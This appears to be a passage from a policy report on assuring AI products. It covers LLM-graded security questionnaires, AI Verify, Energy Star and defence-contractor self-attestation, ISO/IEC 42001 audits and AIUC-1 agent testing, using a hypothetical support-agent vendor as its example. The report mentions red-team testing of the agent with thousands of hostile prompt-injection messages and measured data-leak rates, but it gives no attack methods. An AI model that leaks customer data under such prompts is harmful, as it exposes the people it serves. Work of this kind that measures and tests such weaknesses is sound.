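The quality of the written answers varies widely, and until 2025 buyers had to interpret them without help. That June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade answers to the alliance's cloud-security questionnaire, and in November it extended the service to the AI-CAIQ. The model scores each question and each domain against the alliance's implementation guidance. The company gets a detailed report, which the alliance doesn't publish, and a badge if it passes. A company that fails can revise its answers and resubmit. At launch, alliance members could resubmit without limit and other companies up to ten times.

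In *Valid-AI-ted*, Reavis (2025) argued for automated grading because the registry held more than 4,000 assessments. A model could grade them all by the same standard and return comments within minutes, whereas manual spot checks took weeks.

Asked about prompt injection, Tarnbrook might say that it takes the threat seriously and follows industry best practice. Or it might say that the head of engineering sends the agent 2,000 hostile messages before each release, blocks the release if more than two of them extract customer data, and keeps the results for two years. A language model can easily recognise that the first answer is empty and the second is specific. It can also notice when an answer covers only part of the question. It could catch some contradictions too, such as a claim that the agent handles no personal data alongside a description of how it looks up orders.

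But the second answer would read the same if Tarnbrook had never sent those 2,000 messages. A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because the evidence is in Tarnbrook's test logs and the grader has only its written answers. In its launch statement, the Cloud Security Alliance promised buyers assurance that a company had done the assessment with care and had "achieved a robust security baseline". This went too far, because a good grade is some evidence of care but is evidence of security only if the answers are true. The alliance later claimed less for the AI version of the badge, which it tied to the quality of the self-assessment.

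Resubmission makes the grade harder to interpret. A company that learns from its report that its incident plan is thin can raise its score by improving the plan or just by describing the existing one better. The alliance also licenses the scoring rubric and the prompts to software vendors, so a company could buy a tool that drafts answers to suit the grader. Failed attempts stay private, as they do with the strict certifier in the model by Farhi and colleagues. If a weak set of answers had an independent one-in-five chance of passing each time, a company with one submission and ten retries would pass at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. Real retries aren't independent, and a consistent grader would fail the same text every time, but a buyer who knew the number of attempts could better judge the badge.

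In the longer term, Reavis wants the registry to draw evidence continuously from companies' configuration settings, audit logs and monitoring systems, and Valid-AI-ted to judge it. This would deal with part of the problem, because a setting read directly from a live system is much harder to fake than a written statement about it. But many of the controls concern people's behaviour, and no log would show whether Tarnbrook's managers took a risk review seriously.

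GovRAMP's *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026) is a form for companies selling AI products to US governments. A vendor fills in one form per product, describing the product's architecture, data handling, governance and risks. GovRAMP says the form is meant to start the buyer's enquiries and is not intended as a full compliance tool.

### Running the tests yourself

Tarnbrook could also replace some of its descriptions with measurements by using AI Verify, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched for this purpose in 2022. A foundation now maintains it as free, open-source software. It includes a checklist, on which a company documents its processes under 11 principles such as transparency and human oversight, and technical tests that the company runs on its own system.

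The original tests would have been of little use to Tarnbrook because they covered fairness, robustness and explainability in conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a tool that runs benchmarks and hostile prompts against language models and the applications built on them. In 2025 the authority extended the checklist to generative AI and published a draft "starter kit" for testing applications such as Tarnbrook's. The kit concentrated on made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data and vulnerability to hostile prompts, which are close to what the retailer originally wanted to know about.

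AI Verify produces a report but does not pass or fail a system. Singapore sets no ethical threshold and does not guarantee that a system tested with AI Verify is safe or unbiased. The result is still a self-attestation because the company chooses which version to test, what to ask it, and whether to share the results.

That choice can matter even if every number is genuine. Suppose Tarnbrook's agent leaks an address in response to one hostile message in a thousand. A run of 1,000 such messages has a 37% chance of finding no leak (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If Tarnbrook does three runs and shows its clients the best one, it has a 75% chance of being able to report no leaks. A developer can address this with little effort by publishing the version tested, the test messages and the results of every run. Sceptical clients can then repeat the test, which makes it much more valuable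 to them. Full publication also lets developers tune their systems to the published messages, but keeping back a fresh set for checking avoids that problem.

### Invented products and the Energy Star label

Energy Star, an American government label for energy-efficient products, relied largely on manufacturers' own claims until 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested what would happen if those claims were false and published the results in *Energy Star Program* (2010).

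Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up four fake manufacturers, all of which easily became Energy Star partners, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010). The fake firms submitted 20 non-existent products with invented energy savings. The programme approved 15, rejected two and never responded about the other three. The investigators began with ordinary products. When those passed without real scrutiny, they tried odder ones to see whether anyone was checking, one investigator said in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*. The programme approved a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" that was a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies asked to buy two of the approved products after finding the fake firms on the list of partners, according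 to The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*.

Energy Star had automated much of its approval process. The Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the programme jointly with the Department of Energy, replied that tests of products already on sale and policing by the industry kept standards up, according to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*. There was evidence for this. The agency's inspector general had tested 60 labelled products for a 2009 report, and all but one met the standard.

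These two results are compatible. GAO measured how often a false claim got through, and the inspector general measured how often the claims on real products were false. A scheme that approves most false claims can still have few false labels if few applicants lie. For example, if a scheme approves every true claim and three-quarters of the false ones, and five of 100 applications are false, about 4% of the approved products don't deserve the label. If 50 are false, the figure is 43%. With screening this poor, the label's accuracy depends almost entirely on who applies. A good record among today's applicants is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once the label becomes valuable enough to attract dishonest ones.

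In April 2010 the two agencies ended automatic approval and began reviewing laboratory reports before a manufacturer could use the label. From 2011 they required tests in recognised laboratories and approval by an independent certification body, so third-party certification had replaced self-attestation within a year.

### What defence contractors reported

A stronger test would compare what real companies said about themselves with what an assessor found. Some evidence of this kind exists for American defence contractors. Those that handle sensitive government information must follow 110 security requirements, and since late 2020 many have had to file a score showing how fully they comply. A company starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

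MORSECORP, a contractor for the US Army and Air Force, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. The 246-point gap is more than three-quarters of the scale. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the resulting claims, according to the US Department of Justice. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of that.

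This was still a first-party assessment, because the consultant worked for MORSECORP. The finding was unwelcome and apparently competent, so hired assessors can be honest. But the company controlled what was done with the finding, and the government continued to see the earlier score of 104 for eleven months.

A self-attestation can also misstate which system it covers. Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 in December 2020, and an outsider who saw it would have had no reason to ask which system had been scored. The Justice Department alleged that the score described a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. The university's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle in September 2025.

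Neither case shows how common such errors are, because cases reach the Justice Department through complaints, and people complain about serious errors. A broader 2019 audit of contractors' networks by the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the security requirements they had agreed to. This is evidence of a general problem, but it does not provide an error rate for AI questionnaires.

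The department concluded that it could not rely on self-assessment for most of its sensitive information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) now has three levels, one of which a company can reach in two ways:

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 basic ones | The company | Every year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | 110 | The company | Every three years |
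| Level 2, certified | The same 110 | An authorised third-party assessor | Every three years |
| Level 3 | The 110 and 24 more | The Defense Department, after a Level 2 certification | Every three years |

The contract determines which row applies. Self-assessments began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, and the department's rules scheduled certified Level 2 for a year later and Level 3 for November 2027. The department estimated that 63% of affected companies would need only Level 1, 35% would need a Level 2 certification, and 2% would be allowed to assess themselves at Level 2. It almost abolished self-attestation except for companies with the least sensitive information.

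CMMC also lets companies pass with gaps at Level 2, but on much tighter terms than the AI-CAIQ. A company must score at least 88 out of 110 and meet the most important requirements. It then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps before its conditional status expires. Level 1 allows no gaps. An AI scheme that accepts "yes, with minor gaps" could adopt the three Level 2 limits without using auditors.

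At every level, including the certified ones, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The department added the audit but kept self-attestation, partly because it can take a named person's false statement to court.

### Promises to the White House

Self-attestations about AI itself are harder to check. The closest thing to a test involves the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in three rounds from July 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models before release, protect the model files from theft and report publicly on what their systems can and can't do. These were promises about future conduct, not statements of fact, but the companies used them much like self-attestations, as public assurances with no auditor to verify them.

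Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was little more than half of the available points, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model files was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Companies have decent reasons not to publish the details of their security, and some of the 16 may have had excellent protection. But outsiders can't distinguish those companies from ones that did nothing, and the commitment didn't require companies to provide evidence that would let them. The low scores are therefore better evidence about the design of the commitments than about the companies' honesty.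 A scheme owner who wants attestations that outsiders can check has to specify in advance what each company must disclose.

### Cyber Essentials and the kind of firm that applies

Cyber Essentials sets requirements in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. In the audit for Cyber Essentials Plus, the certification body scans a sample of devices for known weaknesses, sends test files to see whether the defences stop them, and checks how staff log in.

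The five controls themselves are effective. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) took 200 known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet and worked out what would happen in small firms with and without the controls. The controls would have stopped or limited the great majority of the attacks. However, the study assumed that firms really had the controls, which a self-assessment doesn't establish.

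Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cites a figure that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This doesn't show that certification caused the difference, because organisations choose whether to certify. A company that volunteers for a security scheme probably has somebody who cares about security, and it might have made few claims anyway.

Selection alone can make a certificate look effective. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and the certificate changes nothing. If four in five certified firms are careful but only one in five uncertified firms are, the claim rate is 2.8% for certified firms and 8.2% for the others, so the certificate appears to prevent about two-thirds of claims. For selection to explain the whole 92% difference, the uncertified firms would have to be 12.5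 times as risky on average as the certified ones before anyone got a certificate. That gap is large enough that the controls seem likely to explain part of the difference. Differences in size, industry and readiness to claim could explain some of the rest.

The figure also combines basic and Plus certificates, so a scheme owner can't use it to work out how much the outside test adds. Even separate figures would need careful interpretation, because Plus firms chose first to get certified and then to pay for the outside test. It would be better to test a random sample of basic certificate holders free of charge and publish the share that fail. With a sample of 100 firms and a true failure rate of 20%, the estimate would usually be within eight percentage points of the true rate. An AI registry could do the same with its Level 1 entries, and would learn more about their accuracy than it could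 by grading them.

Selection is less of a problem for a buyer. The retailer doesn't much care whether certification made Tarnbrook careful or only careful firms get certified, since the certificate indicates a careful firm either way. But once large clients require the certificate, careless firms apply too, and if nobody checks their answers, it no longer distinguishes them from careful ones. Less trustworthy firms can even be more likely to get certified. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

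### Why use it at all

The case for self-attestation is better than examples such as the petrol-powered alarm clock suggest.

Self-attestation is cheap enough for small firms. A company can list a Level 1 questionnaire without paying an auditor, and in 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance charged non-members $595 for the automated grade. A registry with thousands of entries is more useful to a buyer drawing up a shortlist than one with a few dozen thoroughly audited companies. If most self-attesting companies would otherwise publish no statement, it is fair to compare self-attestation with a sales demonstration rather than with an audit.

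The company also knows more than any auditor will learn in a week. If its incentives aren't badly wrong, its own account can be more detailed and more current than a certificate. Tarnbrook could update its answers the day after it changes the agent, whereas an auditor might not return for a year. Filling in the form is also useful in itself, because someone who has to describe how the company tests its agent may discover that the company doesn't test it.

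Because Tarnbrook's answers are published, a competitor, client, journalist or former employee can read them and object, but only to claims they have the information to contradict. Clients will notice if the agent is often offline, but if nobody reviewed the training data, the only person likely to object is someone who works there.

Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by choosing not to check its claims. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually gets 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This gives the people most likely to know that a score is false a reason to report it, as the MORSECORP case illustrates.

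Tarnbrook's retailer cannot use the act, which covers only claims on government money. The retailer may be able to sue for misrepresentation if it relied on a false answer. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, but it can pursue only a few of them. The retailer is better protected if it attaches Tarnbrook's completed questionnaire to the contract and has Tarnbrook warrant that the answers are true and that it will report any change. This makes the self-attestation a guarantee, but its value depends on Tarnbrook's ability to pay, and a firm of 60 people may have to rely on its insurance.

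How well liability deters false answers depends on how likely they are to be discovered. If one in 20 is discovered, the penalty has to exceed 20 times what the company gained from it before lying loses money on average. Random checks by the scheme owner and protection for employees who report false answers both make discovery more likely.

Liability also depends on the wording. No court will find that Tarnbrook lied when it wrote that it takes security seriously, but a statement that the head of engineering sends 2,000 hostile messages before every release can be checked, because several employees know whether it is true. A grader like Valid-AI-ted cannot verify that statement, but by rejecting the vague version it can push the company to make a claim that somebody else could prove false.

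## Certifying a management system under ISO/IEC 42001

If Tarnbrook claims that its head of engineering sends the agent 2,000 hostile messages before every release, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can ask to see the results from the last few releases. That is a much stronger check than a questionnaire whose answers nobody verifies. But the auditor mainly checks whether Tarnbrook follows its own rules, and the standard lets Tarnbrook decide how strict those rules are.

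### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. Its first three clauses are introductory, and a company applying for certification has to meet the other seven. Under clause 4, the company works out whom its AI affects and sets the scope of its management system. Under clause 5, senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, and clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents. Under clause 8, the company carries out its plans. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and have its managers review the system, and clause 10 requires it to correct failures and their causes.

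ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 have the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to either already has many of the processes it needs. A company with neither may need extra time to set up regular reviews and formal risk management, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

Most of the AI-specific requirements are in clause 6. The company must carry out an AI risk assessment by identifying what could stop it from meeting its AI objectives, estimating how likely and serious each risk is, and comparing the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then decides what to do about the risks it won't accept.

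It also has to carry out an AI system impact assessment, which covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. The same event can look very different in the two assessments. A leaked address might bring Tarnbrook a complaint and perhaps lose it a client, but it could put a customer hiding from a violent former partner in mortal danger. The company has to take the impact assessment into account when it assesses its risks, so that it doesn't judge a leak only by the harm to itself.

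Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, as Sigman (2025), an auditor at the American firm Schellman, explains in *ISO 42001*. The last column gives an example of what each group of controls could involve at Tarnbrook.

| Group of controls | Number | Example at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | A written policy on what the agent may do |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for staff to report concerns |
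| Resources | 5 | A list of the data, tools and skills the agent depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | A record of how a leak would affect customers |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards |
| Data | 5 | Checks on the help pages the agent searches |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions for retailers and notices of incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Rules for the AI tools its own staff use |
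| Suppliers and customers | 3 | An agreed split of duties with the model's developer |

A company doesn't have to use all 38 controls and may add others. It lists the controls it needs in a Statement of Applicability, where it also justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Tarnbrook trains no model, so it could reasonably exclude a control on preparing training data, but it would still have to vet the model's developer. Excluding data quality would be harder to justify, because the agent takes its answers from clients' help pages.

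### Two certified firms can have very different limits

The standard sets no maximum error rate. Suppose Tarnbrook allows its agent to leak an address in response to at most one hostile message in 50,000, while a competitor allows one in 500. Both companies test every release, keep the results and report them to their managers. Tarnbrook's latest version leaks once in 20,000 messages and the competitor's once in 800, so only the competitor has met its limit. If Tarnbrook released its version anyway, against its own procedure, the auditor could record a nonconformity, and Tarnbrook would then have the worse audit report even though its agent leaks 25 times less often.

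The rules for auditors in ISO/IEC 42006 limit companies' freedom here. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces many of these rules. The auditor has to confirm that the company has identified the controls needed for its risks, and that its risk assessment properly reflects what it does. An auditor would probably question a competitor that accepted one leak in five messages. But the auditor has no published figure to compare one in 500 with, and the competitor needs only a reasoned case for that rate.

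The audit is meant partly to determine whether the company has achieved its AI objectives, which gives a cautious company a reason to set easy ones.

There is a good case for leaving the limits open. Sigman's list of organisations that have sought or are considering certification includes model developers, law firms and advertising-technology companies, and no single error limit would suit them all. A scheme owner who works with one kind of product can add a limit, for example by requiring an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a leak rate below one in 10,000 on a specified test. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) expressly allows for this, so a product scheme can use the management-system certificate as part of its evidence without repeating the same checks.

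### From gap analysis to certificate

Tarnbrook would start with a gap analysis, comparing what it does now with what the standard requires. NSAI, the Irish standards and certification body, then expects an applicant to fill the gaps and run the new system before the audit. *Final Audit Evidence Collection for ISO 42001 AIMS*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult, puts the number of mandatory documents at more than 20.

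The certification body can't do this preparation, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it from giving clients company-specific advice or carrying out their internal audits. It may hold a preliminary visit, but only to settle the scope and check whether the company is ready. Tarnbrook also needs an internal auditor who doesn't audit their own work. In a firm of 60 people, that could be someone from finance with some training, or an outsider.

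In its application, Tarnbrook states the scope it wants, which processes it outsources and which consultants have helped it. The certification body has to make sure that Tarnbrook's risk assessment covers the services the agent depends on that fall outside that scope, including the rented model.

Stage 1 is mostly a document review. It usually takes two days, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a client note from the certification body LRQA. The auditor interviews senior managers and reads the policy, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the records of internal audits. Tarnbrook gets a report on anything that might later count as a nonconformity, and has time to fix it. LRQA confirms stage 2 only after an independent review of the stage 1 report.

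In stage 2 the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. If Tarnbrook's procedure requires a test before each release, the auditor might pick a few releases from the past year, ask for the test results, and ask an engineer what happened when a version failed. By this time the company must have completed at least one internal audit and one management review covering the scope.

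The auditor classes each nonconformity as major or minor. Under LRQA's definitions, a major one means part of the system is missing or doesn't work, or there is serious doubt whether the company can meet its objectives or obligations. A minor one is a weakness that hasn't yet had a significant effect. It would probably be major if Tarnbrook had a procedure for impact assessments but had never done one, and minor if it had done five and forgotten to get one of them approved.

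Tarnbrook has to find the cause and propose a correction itself; the auditor may not suggest either. For a major nonconformity, the certification body has to verify the correction before it issues a certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept Tarnbrook's plan, so a company can receive its certificate while it still has known weaknesses.

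Someone who took no part in the audit makes the certification decision. The certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the renewal year. The first must take place within 12 months of the decision. LRQA normally visits every six months. Each surveillance audit covers complaints, internal audits, earlier nonconformities and recent changes. Sigman adds that auditors recheck a sample of the Annex A controls.

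If LRQA finds a major nonconformity during a surveillance audit, it normally returns within three months, and it treats that visit as the first step towards suspension. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. Most suspensions last no more than six months, after which the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope.

Tarnbrook must also promptly tell the certification body about changes that may affect its management system, such as a new owner, the loss of key staff or a major change to its processes. A new version of the rented model could suddenly change the agent's behaviour without clearly fitting any of these categories. The next surveillance audit might be months away, and even then the auditor would mainly ask how Tarnbrook had managed the change.

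To renew the certificate, the certification body must finish auditing the whole system again before the three years are up. If it misses that deadline, it can still restore the certificate within six months by completing the outstanding work. After that, Tarnbrook would have to repeat at least stage 2.

### Who audits, and for how many days

The audit cycle comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management-system certification. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI, but it was published in July 2025, so earlier certificates predate the final text. ANAB, the American accreditation body, now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. In India, under NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), certification bodies were to use a draft until the final version appeared.

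Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree and at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that includes AI management-system audits, and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three full management-system audits. The team must understand machine learning, bias, data quality and the client's industry, and can bring in technical experts.

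An auditor with one year of AI experience can recognise that a company has never tested for prompt injection, but may not be able to judge whether a company's 2,000 hostile test messages are any good. The team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are enough until some time in 2027. The committee had little choice, since a new standard has few experienced auditors, but this means a security specialist may lead the audit for an early certificate.

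ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how far a certification body can compete by offering a shorter audit. An annex sets the number of auditor days, based on how many people work on AI and on the company's role. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an American audit firm, gives a table of these estimates. Two of its rows could apply to Tarnbrook:

| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
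|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 46 to 65 | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days | 13 days |

Only people whose work affects the AI management system count towards the length of the initial audit, and Sensiba converts part-time work to full-time equivalents. Suppose Tarnbrook is a provider and 15 of its engineers and product managers work on the agent full time. Suppose also that ten people who set it up for clients spend half their time on it, four in security, legal and management spend a quarter, and one contractor tests it two days a week. The total is 15 + 5 + 1 + 0.4 = 21.4 full-time equivalents, which puts Tarnbrook in the upper row at 4.5 auditor days. If all 60 employees counted, the audit would take seven auditor days, for example two auditors for three and a half days each.

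Tarnbrook's role is also debatable. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's definition, a producer designs and trains AI models, which Tarnbrook doesn't do. Sensiba's definition includes anyone responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying products that use AI systems, which describes Tarnbrook quite well. If the scope includes the AI tools its staff use, Tarnbrook is also a user and so has several roles. Depending on these choices, it could need from 4.5 to 13 days.

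The certification body then adjusts the figure. NSAI applies percentages for regulated industries, complex systems, sensitive uses and dependence on third parties. If these added 20% for an agent that handles personal data and issues refunds, seven days would become 8.4. NSAI explains the calculation to each client. Tarnbrook should ask any certification body for the same explanation, because a quote for very few days may rest on a headcount that the auditor later rejects.

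For older standards, the usual rule is that a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, and a renewal about two-thirds. In the seven-day case, that would mean roughly 2.3 days in each of the next two years and 4.7 days for the renewal. Published accounts of actual audits vary. Sigman gives one to two days for stage 1 and one to three weeks for stage 2, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives three to nine days or more for stage 2. On the 4.5-day estimate, a two-day stage 1 would leave two and a half days to examine everything Tarnbrook does in practice.

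### What auditors sample, and whether they test the agent

Auditors cannot examine everything in that time, so they work from samples. They must tell the company this at the closing meeting and again in the report. LRQA warns its clients that an audit without findings does not mean there are no problems.

In the previous section's example, Tarnbrook made 40 changes to its agent last year and skipped the test for two of them. If the auditor picks five changes at random, there is a 76% chance that all five have test results. A company that skipped 15 of its 40 tests would pass the same check only 8% of the time. This kind of audit is therefore much more likely to find frequent lapses than occasional ones. That is reasonable for a management system, but one untested change can expose a retailer's customers.

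The ISO/IEC 42006 requirements that NABCB lists do not oblige an auditor to test the agent itself. LRQA mentions "functional testing", but it means testing whether controls, committees, risk assessments and complaint procedures work, with a sample that takes account of how many AI products or users the company has. An auditor may well ask for a demonstration, but a few messages reveal almost nothing about a 1-in-20,000 failure.

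Even a technical expert on the team would have no agreed pass mark for some questions. The AIQI Consortium notes that no widely adopted standard fully covers whether a model performs consistently after retraining or a change of technology. Tarnbrook faces this question whenever its supplier updates the model.

Auditors may also have limited access to a company's information. Before the audit, the certification body has to ask whether the company will withhold anything as confidential, including source code and raw data. If the auditors need the withheld material to do their work, the audit can't go ahead until the company grants access. Otherwise, the company may keep it confidential.

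An auditor may also have very little practice to examine. According to AIQI Consortium, a new company might be able to get certified before it is fully operational, as long as it can show that it has suitable policies, procedures and governance. A retailer that buys from such a company soon after certification may be one of the first to see how the procedures work with real customers.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, which addresses the risk that buyers will mistake it for a product test. The audit is also not a legal compliance audit, so a certificate alone doesn't establish that Tarnbrook complies with the EU AI Act.

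### How many companies are certified

There is no good public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The ISO Survey is the usual source for worldwide figures, but its 2024 edition (ISO, 2025) covered 16 standards and ISO/IEC 42001 was not among them. The next edition came out in autumn 2026, and Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) describes it as a count of valid accredited certificates at 31 December 2025. Any figure it gave for ISO/IEC 42001 would now be almost a year old and would exclude unaccredited certificates.

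In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that the American accreditation body, ANAB, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. This made BSI the first certification body accredited for the standard by the American, British and Dutch bodies. In July, Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reported accreditation by the Italian body, Accredia. The large certification companies evidently expect customers, but their accreditations don't show how many certificates they have issued.

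Some of the demand for certification comes from large buyers. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from suppliers with certain high-risk uses of AI. Such requirements can quickly increase the number of certificates.

### What older certificates achieved

As with Cyber Essentials, it is hard to separate the effects of certification from existing differences between companies that apply and those that don't. To do this, researchers need data from before and after certification for both certified and uncertified companies.

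Suppose companies that get certified had eight privacy incidents a year beforehand and six afterwards, while similar companies without a certificate went from 12 to 11. The certified companies had 45% fewer incidents in the later year, but they already had a third fewer before the audit. Their annual incidents fell by two and the others' by one, so certification prevented about one incident a year, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

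ISO 14001 is a good comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires an environmental management system but sets no limits on pollution. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. ISO 14001 is a "weak sword" because it requires outside audits, but companies don't have to publish the results and face few sanctions. Certified facilities still reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and regulatory compliance and modelled the decision to get certified.

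This is decent evidence that certification changed something. It is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because the correction for self-selection works only if the researchers have correctly modelled the decision to seek certification. A manager who has just decided to clean up a factory may apply for a certificate at the same time, and the researchers cannot detect the decision to clean up from data on past emissions.

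*Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral et al., 2018) reviewed 94 studies. Most reported benefits, but the results were mixed, and many of the studies relied on questionnaires for managers, who may overrate a system they helped build. The review is therefore stronger evidence of a modest average benefit than of any particular figure.

The best attempt to separate the two explanations concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from large certification bodies with US government injury data and found evidence for both. Workplaces that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20% compared with similar uncertified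 workplaces.

A buyer benefits from both effects, but a scheme owner who hopes to improve an industry should count only the 20%. The employers reported the injuries themselves, which could bias the figure either way. A certified company might record injuries more thoroughly, which would hide some of the improvement, or feel pressure to keep its numbers low, which would exaggerate it.

If ISO/IEC 42001 had an effect of the same size, an agent that made 50 wrongful refunds a month would make about 40. That reduction would be worth having, but it is small compared with the differences the standard permits between companies. In the earlier example, one certified company's agent leaked addresses 25 times as often as the other's.

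### Certificates without a change in practice

An average improvement can also include companies that did not improve. If two-thirds of certified companies cut their failures by 30% and the rest had no reduction, the average reduction would still be 20%.

In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) surveyed American facilities with ISO 14001 certificates about how thoroughly they used the standard in their daily work, and compared the answers with data on toxic emissions. Facilities that used it thoroughly had better environmental results after certification than those that used it superficially, though both groups had passed their audits and held the same certificate. Holding a certificate while using the standard only superficially is an example of the symbol-substance decoupling that Cihon and colleagues warned about, also called ceremonial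 adoption. Because the study relied on managers' descriptions of their own practice, it can't establish exactly how common the problem is, but managers had little reason to exaggerate how superficial their systems were.

The audit cycle makes the same thing possible in AI. Certification bodies agree on the dates of ordinary audits with the client in advance. They can make short-notice or unannounced visits, but these are to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on suspensions. A company could therefore neglect its procedures for ten months and revive them in the two months before an audit.

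Documents are probably also weaker evidence now than they were for ISO 14001 in 2005, because a language model can draft a full set of policies and risk assessments in an afternoon. The AIQI Consortium accepts that companies may use AI to analyse the causes of a nonconformity and propose corrections, but expects a person to evaluate the output and take responsibility for it. An auditor can learn more from material that is hard to produce after the fact, such as dated test logs from throughout the year or an engineer's account of a release the company held back.

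No published study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification makes companies' AI safer. The standard is three years old, and most certificates were issued more recently. The ISO 14001 studies used public data on toxic emissions, and the OHSAS studies used government injury records. No comparable data exist for AI incidents such as wrongful refunds or leaked addresses, which each company defines and counts for itself.

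Researchers wouldn't have to wait for such records. Support agents like Tarnbrook's are open to the public. With the companies' permission, a researcher could send the same test messages to 100 of these agents each quarter and compare the results for companies that got certified with the results for those that did not. A scheme owner could make that permission a condition of certification, and would then learn whether the certificate was worth requiring.

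## Third-party audit and testing of the AI system itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard requires companies to let outsiders test their agents every quarter. To get the certificate, a company has to pass both an audit of its controls and a test of its agent. How much Tarnbrook's retailer can learn from the test depends on which messages the testers send and how many.

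### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company certified under AIUC's standard, counts 51 requirements in six areas. The areas are security, safety, reliability, data privacy, accountability and societal impact (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements. The controls also depend on what the AI agent can do, so an agent that issues refunds needs more controls than one that only answers questions.

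Some requirements concern safeguards the company must build, such as an alert that flags high-risk outputs for human review. Others require it to appoint third parties to test the agent at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists tests for harmful outputs (such as angry replies, bias and deception), outputs outside the agent's purpose, and other high-risk outputs defined in a risk taxonomy. Wrongful refund promises would probably fall in the last group. Tarnbrook should make sure its taxonomy includes them, because otherwise the testers may not look for them.

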